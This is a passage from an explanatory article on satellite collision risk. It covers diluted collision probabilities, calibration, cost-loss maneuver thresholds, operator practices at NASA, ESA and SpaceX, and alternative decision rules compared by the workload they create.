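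*Overcoming Dilution of Collision Probability in Satellite Conjunction Analysis via Confidence Distribution* (2025) takes this concession further and argues that a method needs protection from false confidence only for the proposition that matters, here that the objects will miss. It also argues that the belief functions Martin and colleagues recommend as a cure have the opposite problem. Because they strictly limit belief in false propositions, they also fail to support some true ones. The paper proves that for any true value, there is an interval containing it to which these functions will very often assign no belief at all. If two objects will only just collide, the belief in a collision is zero half the time.

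None of these alternatives gives the operator a better estimate of how often such conjunctions end in collision. The confidence in a collision is a p-value, which measures how compatible the data are with a collision. According to the 2025 paper, as tracking becomes useless, this confidence becomes equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, whether or not the objects will collide. It would then average 50% across conjunctions of which perhaps one in a million ends in collision, so an operator who read it as the chance of a collision would be badly misled.

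### Whether collision probabilities match long-run frequencies

The constructed example simply assumed that the probabilities were calibrated. Real ones may not be, even if every covariance is right. The covariance describes how the predictions would scatter around the true miss if the tracking were repeated many times. The operator needs the reverse, namely how true misses are distributed when the prediction has a certain value. Bayes' theorem links the two:

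density of the true miss, given the prediction ∝ density of the prediction, given the true miss × prior density of the true miss

The prior density describes how common each true miss is before anyone looks at the tracking data. Morris and colleagues, following a 2022 paper by Elkantassi and Davison, show that the standard formula for Pc comes from a uniform prior, in which every point in the encounter plane is equally likely. This prior is constant, so it cancels out. The two remaining densities have the same form because the normal distribution is symmetric, so analysts could use the formula for decades without mentioning a prior.

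No probability distribution can be uniform over an infinite plane. Carpenter and colleagues replaced the plane with the region that analysts screen for conjunctions, and found that this usually changes Pc very little, especially as tracking improves. With such a prior, the chance of a collision before any tracking is the area of the collision circle divided by the area of the region, typically about 1 in a million.

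A more serious problem is that some misses may be more common than others, even if we have no reason to expect one rather than another. If true passes were twice as frequent per square meter close to the satellite as in the rest of the cloud, the correct probability for a poorly tracked conjunction would be about twice the stated one. For the probability to be calibrated, the prior has to be roughly even only over the area that matters for that conjunction. Poor tracking makes that area larger, and an even prior is harder to believe over several kilometers than over a few hundred meters, so the uniform prior is most questionable when tracking is poor.

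Attempts to estimate the prior from past conjunctions have not worked well so far. Carpenter and colleagues assumed that the squared miss distance follows a gamma distribution, a flexible family of curves, and estimated an average miss of about 5.3 km. They call this surprisingly small and suspect numerical problems. Morris and colleagues tried the same method on data from the Hubble Space Telescope, but the fit was so poor that they suspected they had made a mistake and did not publish the result. Even a good fit would be based mostly on distant passes, while collision risk depends on very close ones. Hejduk and Snow, in *CA Risk Assessment Approaches*, report that only about 0.005% of the events in NASA's database had a predicted miss of less than 20 meters.

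Another approach is to compare the total of many collision probabilities with an independent estimate of how often collisions should happen. For conjunctions with probabilities Pc₁, Pc₂ and so on, the chance of at least one collision is

1 − (1 − Pc₁)(1 − Pc₂)(1 − Pc₃)…

For Hubble, which cannot maneuver, this came to about 1.2% over the four years from 2021 to 2024. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 12 in 1,000 such telescopes would be hit over the same period.

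Morris and colleagues did the same calculation for two other satellites and compared the results with a debris-flux model, which treats debris rather like a gas and estimates how often its particles would strike an object of a given size. The two estimates were about the same for the weather satellite NOAA 20. For ICESat-2, which measures the height of ice sheets, the combined collision probabilities gave a much higher risk than the flux model. They had expected the combined probabilities to be too low, if anything, because the uniform prior gives almost no weight to a collision. They conclude that at least one of the two methods must be wrong for ICESat-2. But they compared ICESat-2, at 480 km, with a hypothetical satellite at 520 km in a differently tilted orbit, and this difference in orbits may explain part of the gap.

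Models of long-run frequency can also be checked against actual collisions. *Collision frequency among non maneuverable objects* (García-Pelayo, Fernández de la Cigoña and colleagues, 2026) calculates how often objects that cannot maneuver should hit each other, using the sizes and orbits of tens of thousands of them in May 2016, 2021 and 2026. It averages over the slow rotation of each orbit instead of predicting individual encounters. The calculated frequencies are consistent with the known collisions. This supports the method as a source of base rates, but it does not test Pc, which the calculation does not use. An analyst could test Pc more directly by adding up the Pc values for the same objects and comparing the total with the calculated frequency.

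Morris and colleagues also used messages from 2021 to 2024 to estimate what share of collisions three missions would detect. They assumed a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and a decision one day before closest approach, and averaged Pd over each mission's conjunctions. For a second estimate, they lowered every collision probability above the threshold to 3.1 in a million, as if the satellite had maneuvered, and calculated how far the total risk fell.

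| Satellite | Average Pd | Reduction in total risk implied by collision probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Terra | 71% | 91% |
| Fermi Gamma-ray Space Telescope | 39% | 46% |
| NOAA 20 | 70% | 67% |

If maneuvers always work, the average Pd is roughly the share of collisions with tracked objects that the operator would avoid. With the same threshold, Terra's operators would avoid 71% and Fermi's only 39%. Morris and colleagues call these rates surprisingly low, and the rates exclude debris too small to track. They trust Pd more than the second estimate because it depends only on tracking errors and needs no prior, though it still needs realistic covariances. The true share may be somewhat higher, because a simple average counts every conjunction equally, while larger objects are both more likely to be hit and easier to protect.

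Comparing the two columns is also a weak test of calibration. If the collision probabilities were calibrated, the share of the total risk above the threshold would be about the same as the share of collisions detected, as in the constructed example, where both are 10 out of 60. The columns are close for Fermi and NOAA 20 but 20 points apart for Terra. A few conjunctions with high probabilities can dominate the total for one satellite, so Terra's gap could be due to chance. Three satellites are too few to show whether Pc is calibrated. The historical record isn't enough either, because Carpenter and colleagues count only one collision, the one in 2009, as a missed detection.

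### What a low probability justifies

The Bayesian asks what fraction of conjunctions with a given probability end in collision, which an operator needs to know to decide whether a maneuver is worthwhile. The critic of false confidence instead asks what fraction of collisions the operator would have warning of, which matters for judging whether tracking and thresholds together protect satellites. A fleet manager who knows only the first fraction may believe the fleet is well protected when it still faces most of its original risk.

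If a probability is low because the tracking is poor, and no more data can arrive in time, leaving the satellite where it is may still be the right decision. Hejduk and colleagues conclude that operators should treat diluted probabilities like any others when deciding whether to act. Maneuvering is also less effective when the tracking is poor. With R at 10 meters and S at 1,000 meters, increasing the predicted miss from 200 to 1,000 meters lowers the probability only from 49 to 30 in a million. Lowering it to 5 in a million would take a predicted miss of more than 2 km.

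More data can help operators prevent collisions with far fewer maneuvers. Suppose the operators in the constructed example buy extra tracking for the million poorly tracked conjunctions. The probability rises to 1 in 500 for 20,000 of them and falls to about 1 in 98,000 for the other 980,000. The expected number of collisions is still 50, but 40 of them are now in the smaller group, which is above the threshold. The operators can prevent those 40 with 20,000 extra maneuvers, whereas lowering the threshold would have taken a million extra maneuvers to prevent all 50. Whether the tracking is worth buying depends on its price, but the original probability of 5 in 100,000 was no reason to think they could do without it.

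## How operators choose a threshold for moving a satellite

An operator deciding whether to move a satellite has to weigh the probability of a collision and the damage it would do against the drawbacks of a maneuver. Operators make this comparison in advance when they choose a threshold, the collision probability at which they will move the satellite.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that losing the imaging satellite in the earlier example would cost its company $200 million, including the replacement and the lost business. A maneuver costs $20,000 in fuel, staff time and missed images. If the satellite stays where it is, the expected loss is the collision probability times $200 million. If it moves, the company pays $20,000 and avoids the danger. With C for the cost of the maneuver and L for the loss in a collision, moving is cheaper when

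Pc · L > C, or Pc > C/L

This is the cost-loss rule. Here C/L is 1 in 10,000, so an operator with that threshold is treating a collision as 10,000 times worse than a maneuver. On Monday the probability was 1 in 20,000, so the expected loss was $10,000, less than the cost of the maneuver. If a maneuver cost $5,000, the threshold would be 1 in 40,000, and the operator should have moved the satellite on Monday.

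In practice, a maneuver reduces the risk of collision but doesn't eliminate it, so the operator should compare C with L times the drop in probability. NASA's strategy is to act when the probability is above 1 in 10,000, and Morris and colleagues assume that a maneuver lowers it to 3.1 in a million. Starting from 1 in 10,000, that removes about 97% of the risk, so using the drop instead of the full probability makes little difference. It makes a much larger difference when tracking is poor.

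The rule also assumes that the company weighs a small chance of a huge loss only by its average cost. A company that would go bankrupt without its only satellite may reasonably pay more than that to avoid the risk, and so set a lower threshold. An operator may also reasonably set a lower threshold if it counts the harm that debris would do to other people's satellites, which a purely commercial estimate of L leaves out.

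If all collisions are equally bad and all maneuvers equally burdensome, using the same threshold for every conjunction gives the most protection for a given number of maneuvers. *Risk reduction and collision risk thresholds for missions operated at ESA* (Merz, Bastida Virgili and Braun, 2019) makes this point about the European Space Agency (ESA). An operator who moved a satellite to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision but ignored a 1 in 1,000 chance could remove more risk by doing the reverse.

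### The value of waiting

The simple rule applies when an operator has to decide now. Before the maneuver commitment point, the operator can also wait for more tracking. Suppose Monday's probability had been 1 in 8,000. The expected loss from never moving would be $25,000, so the rule would favor a $20,000 maneuver. But suppose Tuesday's tracking has a one-in-four chance of raising the probability to 1 in 2,000 and a three-in-four chance of lowering it almost to zero. If a late maneuver costs $30,000, an operator who waits and moves only if the probability rises pays $7,500 on average.

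In general, waiting is better when

E[min(C′, Pc′ · L)] < min(C, Pc · L)

Here C′ is the cost of a late maneuver, Pc′ is the updated probability and E is the average over the possible updates. If a late maneuver costs no more than an early one and the probabilities are calibrated, waiting is never worse on average, because the operator can always ignore the new data and act as they would have without it. Waiting can be a mistake if late maneuvers are too expensive or the data may not come. In the example, an operator who got no new tracking would face the $25,000 expected loss from staying put. Waiting would still be better unless the chance of getting no data exceeded about 71%.

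Hall (2019), in *Determining Appropriate Risk Remediation Thresholds from Empirical Conjunction Data*, estimated how many maneuvers operators can avoid by waiting longer to decide. He resampled nearly ten years of archived conjunctions for the Hubble Space Telescope into simulated five-year missions in similar orbits, and looked for the threshold that would keep the total chance of a collision below 1 in 1,000 over the mission. Operators needed 1.1 maneuvers a year if they had to commit 36 hours ahead, 0.7 if they had to commit 24 hours ahead, and 0.3 if they could wait until 6 hours ahead.

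Merz and colleagues found a similar benefit for a large satellite in a polar orbit at about 600 km. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000 and tracking data two days old at closest approach, three maneuvers a year removed 95% of the risk. When the data was half a day old, 1.7 maneuvers a year removed more than 98%. With the fresher data, an operator who accepted a 95% reduction could raise the threshold to 1 in 2,000 and make 0.8 maneuvers a year.

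### Thresholds based on a risk target

Operators rarely publish estimates of C and L. Many operators of satellites in low orbits use a threshold of 1 in 10,000, which Merz and colleagues call a "quasi-standard" that operators presumably often apply without examining it. They noted in 2019 that there was no international standard for avoiding collisions. An ISO standard for this, *Space systems*, reached the publication stage in May 2026.

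An operator can instead start from the total risk they will accept and work back to a threshold, as Hall did. For a target of 1 in 1,000 and a deadline 36 hours ahead, his thresholds varied considerably between missions. As a precaution, he assumed that each mission would also face one conjunction exactly at the threshold and not avoid it.

| Length of mission | Combined radius | Threshold | Maneuvers a year |
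|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 meters | 1 in 2,400 | 0.3 |
| 5 years | 10 meters | 1 in 12,000 | 1.1 |
| 15 years | 10 meters | 1 in 91,000 | 5.7 |
| 5 years | 5 meters | 1 in 2,200 | 0.1 |
| 5 years | 20 meters | 1 in 34,000 | 7.7 |

Hall points out that overstating a satellite's size can greatly increase operators' workload, because doubling the radius to be safe has roughly the same effect as cutting the threshold to a quarter.

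A risk target can conflict with the cost-loss rule. Under that rule, two satellites with the same C and L have the same threshold, and the larger one exceeds it more often. But in Hall's table, the larger satellite has a much lower threshold. If L is the same for both, the operator in the 20-meter case is willing to pay about 16 times as much as the operator in the 5-meter case to prevent the same expected loss.

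ESA's control center usually aims to remove 90% of the collision risk from tracked objects. Its analysts run a model several times with different decision times, tracking accuracies and dates, and pick a threshold that reaches 90% in all or most of the runs. They then check how many maneuvers a year the threshold would require, though that number is usually not a hard limit. For most of the recent missions, they decide whether to prepare a maneuver about one day before closest approach, and can often cancel it later.

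The same threshold can give different results in different orbits. In one of ESA's examples, a threshold of 1 in 10,000 led to 2.9 maneuvers a year at 520 km and 1.8 at 720 km. The higher satellite started with a greater risk of collision, but because air drag is weaker at that height, less risk remained after the maneuvers.

Merz and colleagues expected a new US radar to enlarge the catalog of tracked objects about tenfold, so that keeping the old thresholds would require far more maneuvers than many missions could manage. Their method would then give higher thresholds, a result they find "somewhat unsatisfying". Under the cost-loss rule, finding more debris is not in itself a reason to raise the threshold. But if a satellite has to interrupt its work every few days, each further maneuver may cost more than the last, and a higher cost (C) justifies a higher threshold.

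### SpaceX's lower threshold

SpaceX moves its Starlink satellites at much lower probabilities. In a report to the US Federal Communications Commission, SpaceX (2026) gives its threshold as 3 in 10 million and says it also uses criteria based on miss distance. Under the cost-loss rule, this threshold implies that a collision is about 3.3 million times worse than a maneuver. If a maneuver cost $10, the loss from a collision would have to be about $33 million.

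Such a low ratio of maneuver cost (C) to collision loss (L) is easier to justify for a large, automated fleet. The satellites choose and carry out their own maneuvers, so each maneuver takes little staff time, which lowers C. L may be larger than the price of a satellite because debris from a collision would threaten thousands of others in nearby orbits, most of them owned by the same company. SpaceX still describes the cost of its maneuvers as considerable.

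From December 2025 to May 2026, Starlink satellites made 207,152 avoidance maneuvers: 65,137 by the first generation and 142,015 by the second. That is about 36 a year for each first-generation satellite and 46 for each second-generation one. According to Pultarova (2026), in *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly*, the total for the previous half-year was 148,696. The latest total is about four times that for the six months to May 2024, but the fleet has grown and SpaceX has made its threshold stricter.

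A low threshold cannot make up for a missing or unreliable prediction. SpaceX lists 22 events in the half-year in which a satellite did not reduce the risk to the target level. In three of them, an outage at space-track.org delayed the warning. In the other 19, the prediction for the other object was too late, inconsistent or inaccurate. Five of these 19 involved newly launched satellites that had not yet been properly tracked, and another five involved a single defunct spacecraft with long booms.

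Other operators' maneuvers add to the uncertainty. The ten objects that Starlink satellites avoided most often were all other operators' satellites, not debris. WFTV's *SpaceX urges satellite operators to share flight paths to avoid collisions* (2026) reports that SpaceX counted about 164,000 close approaches in six months that came within four hours of another satellite's unannounced maneuver. Only about half of the operators concerned shared their flight paths. Waiting may not improve the prediction for these close approaches, because the other satellite can maneuver shortly before the two pass and make the latest prediction obsolete.

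SpaceX has arrangements with some operators whose satellites cross its orbits. The other operator is responsible for moving first, well before closest approach. SpaceX takes over that responsibility closer to the approach, so a Starlink satellite can still move if the first maneuver fails or does too little.

### How small remaining risks add up

Hugh Lewis, a professor of astronautics at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each Starlink maneuver reduces the collision probability to about one in a million. That is negligible for one conjunction. But after a million such maneuvers, the expected number of collisions would be one, and if the conjunctions were independent, the chance of at least one would be

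1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

Starlink could pass a million total maneuvers as early as June 2027, and by 2030 it may make more than a million a year.

The collision probability that remains after a typical Starlink maneuver is probably lower than one in a million. That level is above SpaceX's threshold, so a satellite left there would normally have to move again. If every maneuver left a probability of 3 in 10 million, a million maneuvers would carry a 26% chance of at least one collision. If each left a tenth of that, the chance would be about 3%. Lewis's argument holds in all these cases, but the total risk depends on the probability left after each maneuver, which SpaceX's report does not give.

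Conjunctions below the threshold and failures to maneuver also add to the total risk. A single conjunction left at 1 in 10,000 carries as much risk as 333 left at 3 in 10 million, so a few events like the 22 in SpaceX's report could add more to the total than thousands of successful maneuvers.

Because small risks accumulate, an operator can't judge a fleet's safety from one satellite or one maneuver. Accumulation alone doesn't justify a lower threshold, since the cost-loss rule already includes the expected cost of each small risk. The number of conjunctions can also grow faster than the fleet. Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, told Pultarova that doubling the satellites in a band of orbits roughly quadruples the number of pairs that could meet.

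### How much operators differ

The Space Data Association, a group of satellite operators, surveyed its members about how they handle close approaches between objects in orbit. Dan Oltrogge of COMSPOC, a company that analyzes satellite tracking data, told SpaceNews in 2021 that their criteria were "all over the map". For satellites in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 km up, the predicted miss distance that prompted a closer look ranged from 1 to 15 km, depending on the operator. The collision probability that prompted a closer look ranged from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10,000.

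Operators in low orbits were closer to agreement. Most of the seven who answered set their threshold for further analysis between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. One, whose satellites have no thrusters, used 1 in 100. It can change their orbits only by turning them to increase air drag, which can interrupt their work for days, so its C is unusually high. These operators may use a different threshold for deciding to maneuver.

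The operators also differed in how long they waited. Most of those with satellites in low orbits preferred to maneuver about three days before closest approach, even though all who gave a reaction time said they could act within 12 hours. Another preferred to wait until about six hours before. Their targets for the collision probability after a maneuver ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000, so some accepted a remaining risk that would lead others to maneuver.

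*Comparative Analysis of Collision Avoidance Decision-Making Across Organizations* (Ravi, Frueh and colleagues, 2025) tested whether analysts would make the same decision about the same conjunction, which a survey of thresholds cannot show. The six analysts came from ESA, the German and Korean space agencies (DLR and KARI), and the companies GMV and HawkEye 360. Each judged the same 30 conjunctions, which the researchers had adapted from real messages so that most collision probabilities were close to 1 in 10,000. The analysts were told to assume that the other object could not move. They had to make a final decision using messages that ended at least 1.5 days before closest approach.

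The six analysts would have maneuvered in 1, 5, 9, 11, 14 and 17 of the 30 cases. All six agreed on only three cases. Agreement between pairs of analysts ranged from 37% to 87%, but the agreement expected by chance depends on how many maneuvers each analyst chose. The pair who agreed on 87% of cases chose five maneuvers and one, so they would have agreed on about 81% even if each had picked that many cases at random. The pair who agreed on 37% chose 14 and 11, and random picks would have given about 51%.

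Different thresholds explain some of the disagreement, since one organization used 1 in 1,000 and the others used 1 in 10,000. But the analysts were also weighing different things. If they had only applied different thresholds to the same scale, the analyst who chose 17 maneuvers would have included the single case chosen by the most reluctant analyst. The agreement figures imply that he or she did not.

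The analysts gave different reasons for their decisions. One would maneuver after a sudden rise in probability, even below the threshold, but preferred to wait if plenty of time remained. Another wanted to see a worrying trend or a miss distance near 100 meters before maneuvering, and gave high uncertainty as a reason not to move. Two others sometimes treated uncertainty as a reason to move, because better data might raise the probability, but one of them would not move when dilution was severe, since a maneuver large enough to help would cost too much. The analyst most reluctant to maneuver mainly checked whether the probability exceeded 1 in 1,000 or the miss distance was below 100 meters.

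Some of these differences may be sensible. The analysts worked for organizations with different satellites and costs, and Ravi and colleagues deliberately chose difficult cases. Nobody knows which of the 30 decisions were right, so the study measures how consistent the analysts were rather than how skilled. It does show that six trained people can make different decisions even when they have the same probability and the full message behind it.

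### Automating the decision

Ravi and colleagues also trained a long short-term memory network, a neural network that learns from sequences, to make the decision from the last three messages about a conjunction. They simulated 8,000 conjunctions, half of them "collisions", which they defined as passes within 50 meters. They trained the network on 6,400 of these and tested it on the other 1,600. It classified 88% of the test cases correctly and caught 93% of the collisions. Sets of rules written to imitate each analyst caught 28% to 51%, though the researchers had based those rules on only 30 cases.

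The network's decisions were quite different from the analysts'. It recommended maneuvers for eight of the 30 original conjunctions, and no analyst agreed with more than five of those eight. Its decisions also depended little on the collision probability. When the researchers replaced that input with a constant, the network's performance hardly changed, but removing some of the distances made it much worse.

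This is less surprising because the stated probabilities were badly calibrated in the simulated data. The labels depended only on the true miss distance, and half of the events were collisions, although the messages for many of them gave probabilities far below 50%. Relying on those probabilities would therefore have done little to improve the network's predictions.

The same imbalance makes 88% a poor guide to how the network would perform in service. It wrongly flagged about 18% of the harmless events, a rate that would produce about 1,800 false alarms in 10,000 real conjunctions if one ended in collision. That might still be better than moving every time, but an operator would need to test the network on events in realistic proportions. Most of the five organizations favored automating the decision soon. Some analysts wanted such a system only as a filter or second opinion, and some expected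 to need human supervision for the foreseeable future.

### How much risk a threshold of 1 in 10,000 removes

Estimates of how much collision risk the common threshold removes range from almost all to almost none. The lowest comes from COMSPOC, which modeled objects in low orbits using current tracking accuracy and object sizes from several databases. *Improved thresholds and SSA accuracy can reduce most satellite collision risk* (SpaceNews, 2026) reports COMSPOC's finding that most operators remove only 7% of the risk. The table compares this figure with ESA's example and with the results Morris and colleagues calculated from NASA's messages.

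| Estimate | Satellites | Share of risk removed at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| ESA model | Large satellite at 600 km, tracking half a day old | More than 98% |
| ESA model | The same satellite, tracking two days old | 95% |
| NASA messages | Terra | 91% |
| NASA messages | NOAA 20 | 67% |
| NASA messages | Fermi | 46% |
| NASA messages | Hubble, if it could maneuver | 32% |
| COMSPOC model | Typical operators in low orbits | 7% |

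These figures describe different satellites and tracking, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. Using ESA's own model, Merz and colleagues found that an operator with accurate tracking could remove almost all the risk to a satellite near 800 km with a few maneuvers a year. With less accurate public orbit data, the operator would either remove less than half of the risk or need far too many maneuvers.

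The formula for the probability of detection (Pd) in the previous section helps explain how the figure could be as low as 7%. At this threshold, Pd is 7% when the position uncertainty is about 68 times the combined radius. That is 680 meters for a large satellite with a combined radius of 10 meters, but only 136 meters for a small one with a combined radius of 2 meters. The satellites in the ESA and NASA rows are mostly large, so the same rule could well protect a fleet of small ones much less.

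COMSPOC's other results also fit the formula. In its model, lowering the threshold to 1 in a million removes 75% of the risk, and so does making the tracking ten times as accurate. Pd depends on the threshold multiplied by the square of the uncertainty, so dividing the threshold by 100 should have the same effect as dividing the uncertainty by 10. Doing both removes 92% of the risk. A lower threshold adds to the workload by requiring many more maneuvers, which better tracking doesn't necessarily do.

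COMSPOC has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it specializes in commercial tracking services. In 2021 it was already recommending that operators combine data from several sources. In *The confidence deficit in space* (2026), an opinion article about the 7% figure, Oltrogge writes that the software and data needed for better accuracy are "readily available on the commercial market". This interest doesn't make the figure wrong, and NASA's results for Hubble and Fermi also show that the common threshold can leave most of the risk in place. But the 7% figure depends heavily on the sizes and tracking errors in COMSPOC's model, so operators should repeat the calculation with their own satellites' figures before relying on it.

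## What to do when the data are poor: alternative rules and their workload

Besides lowering the threshold, an operator can catch collisions that poor tracking would hide by estimating how high the collision probability (Pc) might go with better data, keeping a zone of uncertainty clear of the satellite, or testing whether the data rule out a collision. All three rules lead to more maneuvers, and specialists disagree about whether an operator with poor data should move the satellite at all.

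### The maximum probability that better data could reveal

Alfano proposed the first rule in 2005. As Hejduk and colleagues describe it, the analyst shrinks the combined covariance a little, keeping its shape and the predicted miss the same, and recalculates Pc. The analyst repeats this until Pc stops rising, then compares the peak with the usual threshold. If the satellite's own position is already well known, the analyst can shrink only the other object's covariance. If Pc isn't diluted, the analyst uses the ordinary value.

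In the earlier example, the combined radius R was 10 meters and the predicted miss distance D was 200 meters. With a position uncertainty S of 1,000 meters, Pc is 49 in a million, but its maximum is 920 in a million. If the threshold is 1 in 10,000, an operator following this rule would therefore maneuver. Hejduk and colleagues give two cases from NASA's archive. In one, Pc was 6 in a billion and its maximum about 5 in a million, so the operator could ignore the event until the next update. In the other, Pc was 7 in 10 million, but its maximum was nearly 5 in 10,000.

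The maximum is not a worst case, because new tracking usually changes the predicted miss and the shape of the covariance. If D halved, the maximum would quadruple.

The maximum Pc rule also doesn't guarantee any particular error rate. If the uncertainty is equal in both directions and the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the maximum exceeds the threshold when D is less than about 61 times R. Suppose two objects are heading for a direct hit and S is 100 times R. Tracking errors would produce a predicted miss that small only 17% of the time, so the probability of detection (Pd) is 17%, compared with zero under ordinary Pc. When S is 50 times R, Pd is 52% under maximum Pc and 50% under ordinary Pc. When S is less than about 43 times R, the two rules always give the same decision. Maximum Pc is useful for finding conjunctions where more data could change the decision, but it is a weak safeguard against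 missed collisions.

### Keeping an ellipse clear of the satellite

For the second rule, the analyst chooses a confidence level, such as 95%, and draws an ellipse around the predicted position of the other object. If the tracking were repeated many times, 95% of such ellipses would contain the true position. The operator moves the satellite if the ellipse touches the collision circle of radius R. When the uncertainty is equal in both directions, the ellipse is a circle of radius 2.45·S. This circle covers the satellite when S is 1,000 meters, because its radius is then 2.4 km, but falls well short of it when S is 50 meters and the radius is 122 meters.

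To remedy false confidence, Balch and colleagues proposed a three-dimensional version with a separate ellipsoid around each object. Both versions limit missed detections. If two objects are going to collide, the true position lies inside the collision circle, so an ellipse that doesn't touch the circle doesn't contain the true position. A 95% ellipse fails in this way at most 5% of the time, however poor the tracking.

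### Testing whether the data rule out a collision

The third rule starts by assuming that the objects will collide and asks how surprising the predicted miss would then be. Morris and colleagues explain a simple version that assumes a direct hit. The analyst divides each component of the predicted miss by its standard deviation, squares the results and adds them:

t = xm²/σx² + ym²/σy²

If the objects are heading for a direct hit, t follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom. The chance of a value at least as large as the observed one is the p-value:

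p = exp(−t/2)

The operator rules out a collision if p is below a chosen threshold, and otherwise moves the satellite. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, the operator would fail to move the satellite before 1 in 10,000 direct hits, whatever the value of S.

When the uncertainties are equal, p is exp(−D²/2S²), which is one of the two factors in the approximate formula for Pc:

Pc ≈ (R²/2S²) · p

The p-value leaves out the factor that causes dilution, so worse tracking can only raise it. It is not the chance of a collision. Carpenter and colleagues note that p-values of 10% to 50% are common several days before closest approach, when they mean only that the data can't yet rule out a small miss distance.

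The center of the satellite lies outside a 95% ellipse exactly when the p-value is below 5%, so the ellipse rule and the p-value rule differ mainly in how they allow for the objects' size.

An analyst can also report a confidence interval for the miss distance, running from the nearest point of the ellipse to the farthest. In the example, the 95% interval is 78 to 322 meters when S is 50 meters, and zero to about 2.6 km when S is 1,000 meters. The interval's width shows how good the data are, which a p-value alone does not. Carpenter and colleagues plotted such intervals over time for a near miss and for a simulated hit. The lower end stayed at zero throughout for the hit, but for the near miss it began to rise 16 hours before closest approach.

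The table shows four rules applied to the example with R at 10 meters and D at 200 meters: a 1 in 10,000 threshold for each of Pc, maximum Pc and the p-value, and a 95% ellipse.

| S (meters) | Pc (per million) | p-value | Ordinary Pc | Maximum Pc | 95% ellipse | p-value rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49 | 98% | Stay | Move | Move | Move |
| 141 | 920 | 37% | Move | Move | Move | Move |
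| 70 | 172 | 1.7% | Move | Move | Stay | Move |
| 50 | 7 | 0.03% | Stay | Stay | Stay | Move |
| 40 | 0.1 | 0.0004% | Stay | Stay | Stay | Stay |

No rule is the most cautious in every row without requiring some maneuvers to avoid very small risks. An operator using the 95% ellipse would dismiss a conjunction at 70 meters with a collision probability of 172 in a million, while the p-value rule would lead an operator to maneuver at 50 meters to avoid a chance of 7 in a million.

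The stated error rates also depend on a realistic covariance. If the covariance is too small by a factor of 1.6, a 95% ellipse misses about 15% of direct hits instead of 5%, and a p-value threshold of 1 in 10,000 misses about 1 in 300 of them.

Elkantassi and Davison (*Space Oddity?*, 2021) applied a version of the test to the 2009 collision between Iridium 33 and Cosmos 2251, using a predicted miss of 698 meters, a safety distance of 20 meters and assumed tracking errors. The collision probability (Pc) was about 1 in 87,000, too low to prompt a maneuver at the common threshold. The p-value was between 0.1% and 0.7%, depending on the approximation. That is above 1 in 10,000, so an operator using that as the p-value threshold would have maneuvered.

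The result depends on that threshold. Carpenter and colleagues later suggested about 1%, at which the operator would have dismissed the 2009 conjunction too. They reasoned that if the chance of a collision before any tracking is 1 in a million, missing 1% of collisions gives odds of about 1 in 10,000. But the odds that a flagged conjunction is a real collision also depend on how many harmless conjunctions the rule flags. They are about 1 in 10,000 if the rule flags 1% of all conjunctions, and 1 in 100,000 if it flags 10%.

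### How many more maneuvers the rules require

Hejduk and colleagues tested ordinary Pc, maximum Pc and a 95% ellipse on about 11,000 conjunctions from 2017 and 2018, involving 12 NASA satellites at around 700 km. The table shows how many diluted events would have required action at a Pc threshold of 1 in 10,000.

| Time of decision | Ordinary Pc | Maximum Pc | 95% ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days before closest approach | 59 | 111 | 378 |
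| 2 days before | 48 | 95 | 364 |
| 1 day before | 33 | 75 | 335 |

One day before closest approach, maximum Pc more than doubles the number of diluted events that call for action, and the ellipse rule multiplies it by ten. Maximum Pc increases total workload less, by a factor of about 1.6, because only 40% to 45% of the events that call for action are diluted. Waiting from three days to one day before closest approach reduces the count by 44% under ordinary Pc but by only 11% under the ellipse rule.

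Hejduk and Snow repeated the exercise with the 2018–2023 messages described earlier and a larger, three-sigma ellipse, which in two dimensions corresponds to about 99% confidence. This table gives the number of all events, not just diluted ones, per satellite per year, one day before closest approach.

| Lowest altitude of satellite | Ordinary Pc | Maximum Pc | Three-sigma ellipse |
|---|---|---|---|
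| 600–800 km | 1.1 | 2.3 | 78 |
| 350–500 km | 7.8 | 11.4 | 247 |

Hejduk and Snow think most operators could cope with the extra events under maximum Pc. In the lower band, satellites already have to fire their thrusters regularly to stay in orbit, and operators can often adjust one of those burns to avoid a conjunction. The ellipse rule would require a maneuver about every five days in the higher band and two every three days in the lower one, which Hejduk and Snow think is more than operators would accept.

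Morris and colleagues report a preliminary NASA estimate that using the p-value rule with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 would lead to about eight times as many maneuvers as ordinary Pc. That estimate may be too low, because the threshold is stricter than a three-sigma ellipse, which multiplied the number of events by about 30 in the lower band and 70 in the higher one. In their NASA data from about 12 hours before closest approach, Elkantassi and colleagues also found a larger increase. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, ordinary Pc flagged 315 events and the p-value flagged 11,576, about 37 times as many.

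Raising the p-value threshold to 10% cut the number of flagged events from 11,576 to 5,246, but the rule no longer flagged 79 of the 315 events that ordinary Pc had flagged. Better tracking would reduce the number further. When Elkantassi and colleagues cut every position uncertainty to a tenth of its stated size, the rule flagged 1,791 events at the original threshold.

The workload is large because the area the operator must keep clear grows with the square of S. If S is 1,000 meters and R is 10 meters, a 95% ellipse covers about 60,000 times the area of the collision circle. If passes are spread evenly across the ellipse, the operator would make about 60,000 maneuvers for every pass that would have been a collision. For an operator who considers a collision 10,000 times as bad as a maneuver, the maneuvers would do six times as much harm as the collisions they prevent. Each maneuver would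 also have to be large, because it must move the satellite out of an ellipse several kilometers across.

### Whether the p-value separates hits from misses better

Carpenter and colleagues compared Pc and the p-value using 19,317 real encounters, each with at least 20 messages. From each encounter they built an artificial hit by shifting the other object onto the satellite's position, and an artificial miss by shifting it only part of the way. They then added random errors based on the last covariance. For every possible threshold, they plotted the share of hits that went undetected against the share of misses correctly dismissed.

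Both measures worked well when the misses stayed far from the satellite, but when the researchers moved the misses closer, the p-value detected more hits than Pc at any given false-alarm rate. They explain this with the Neyman–Pearson lemma, by which the best test for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses compares how likely the data are under each. The p-value in their study comes from a test of this kind.

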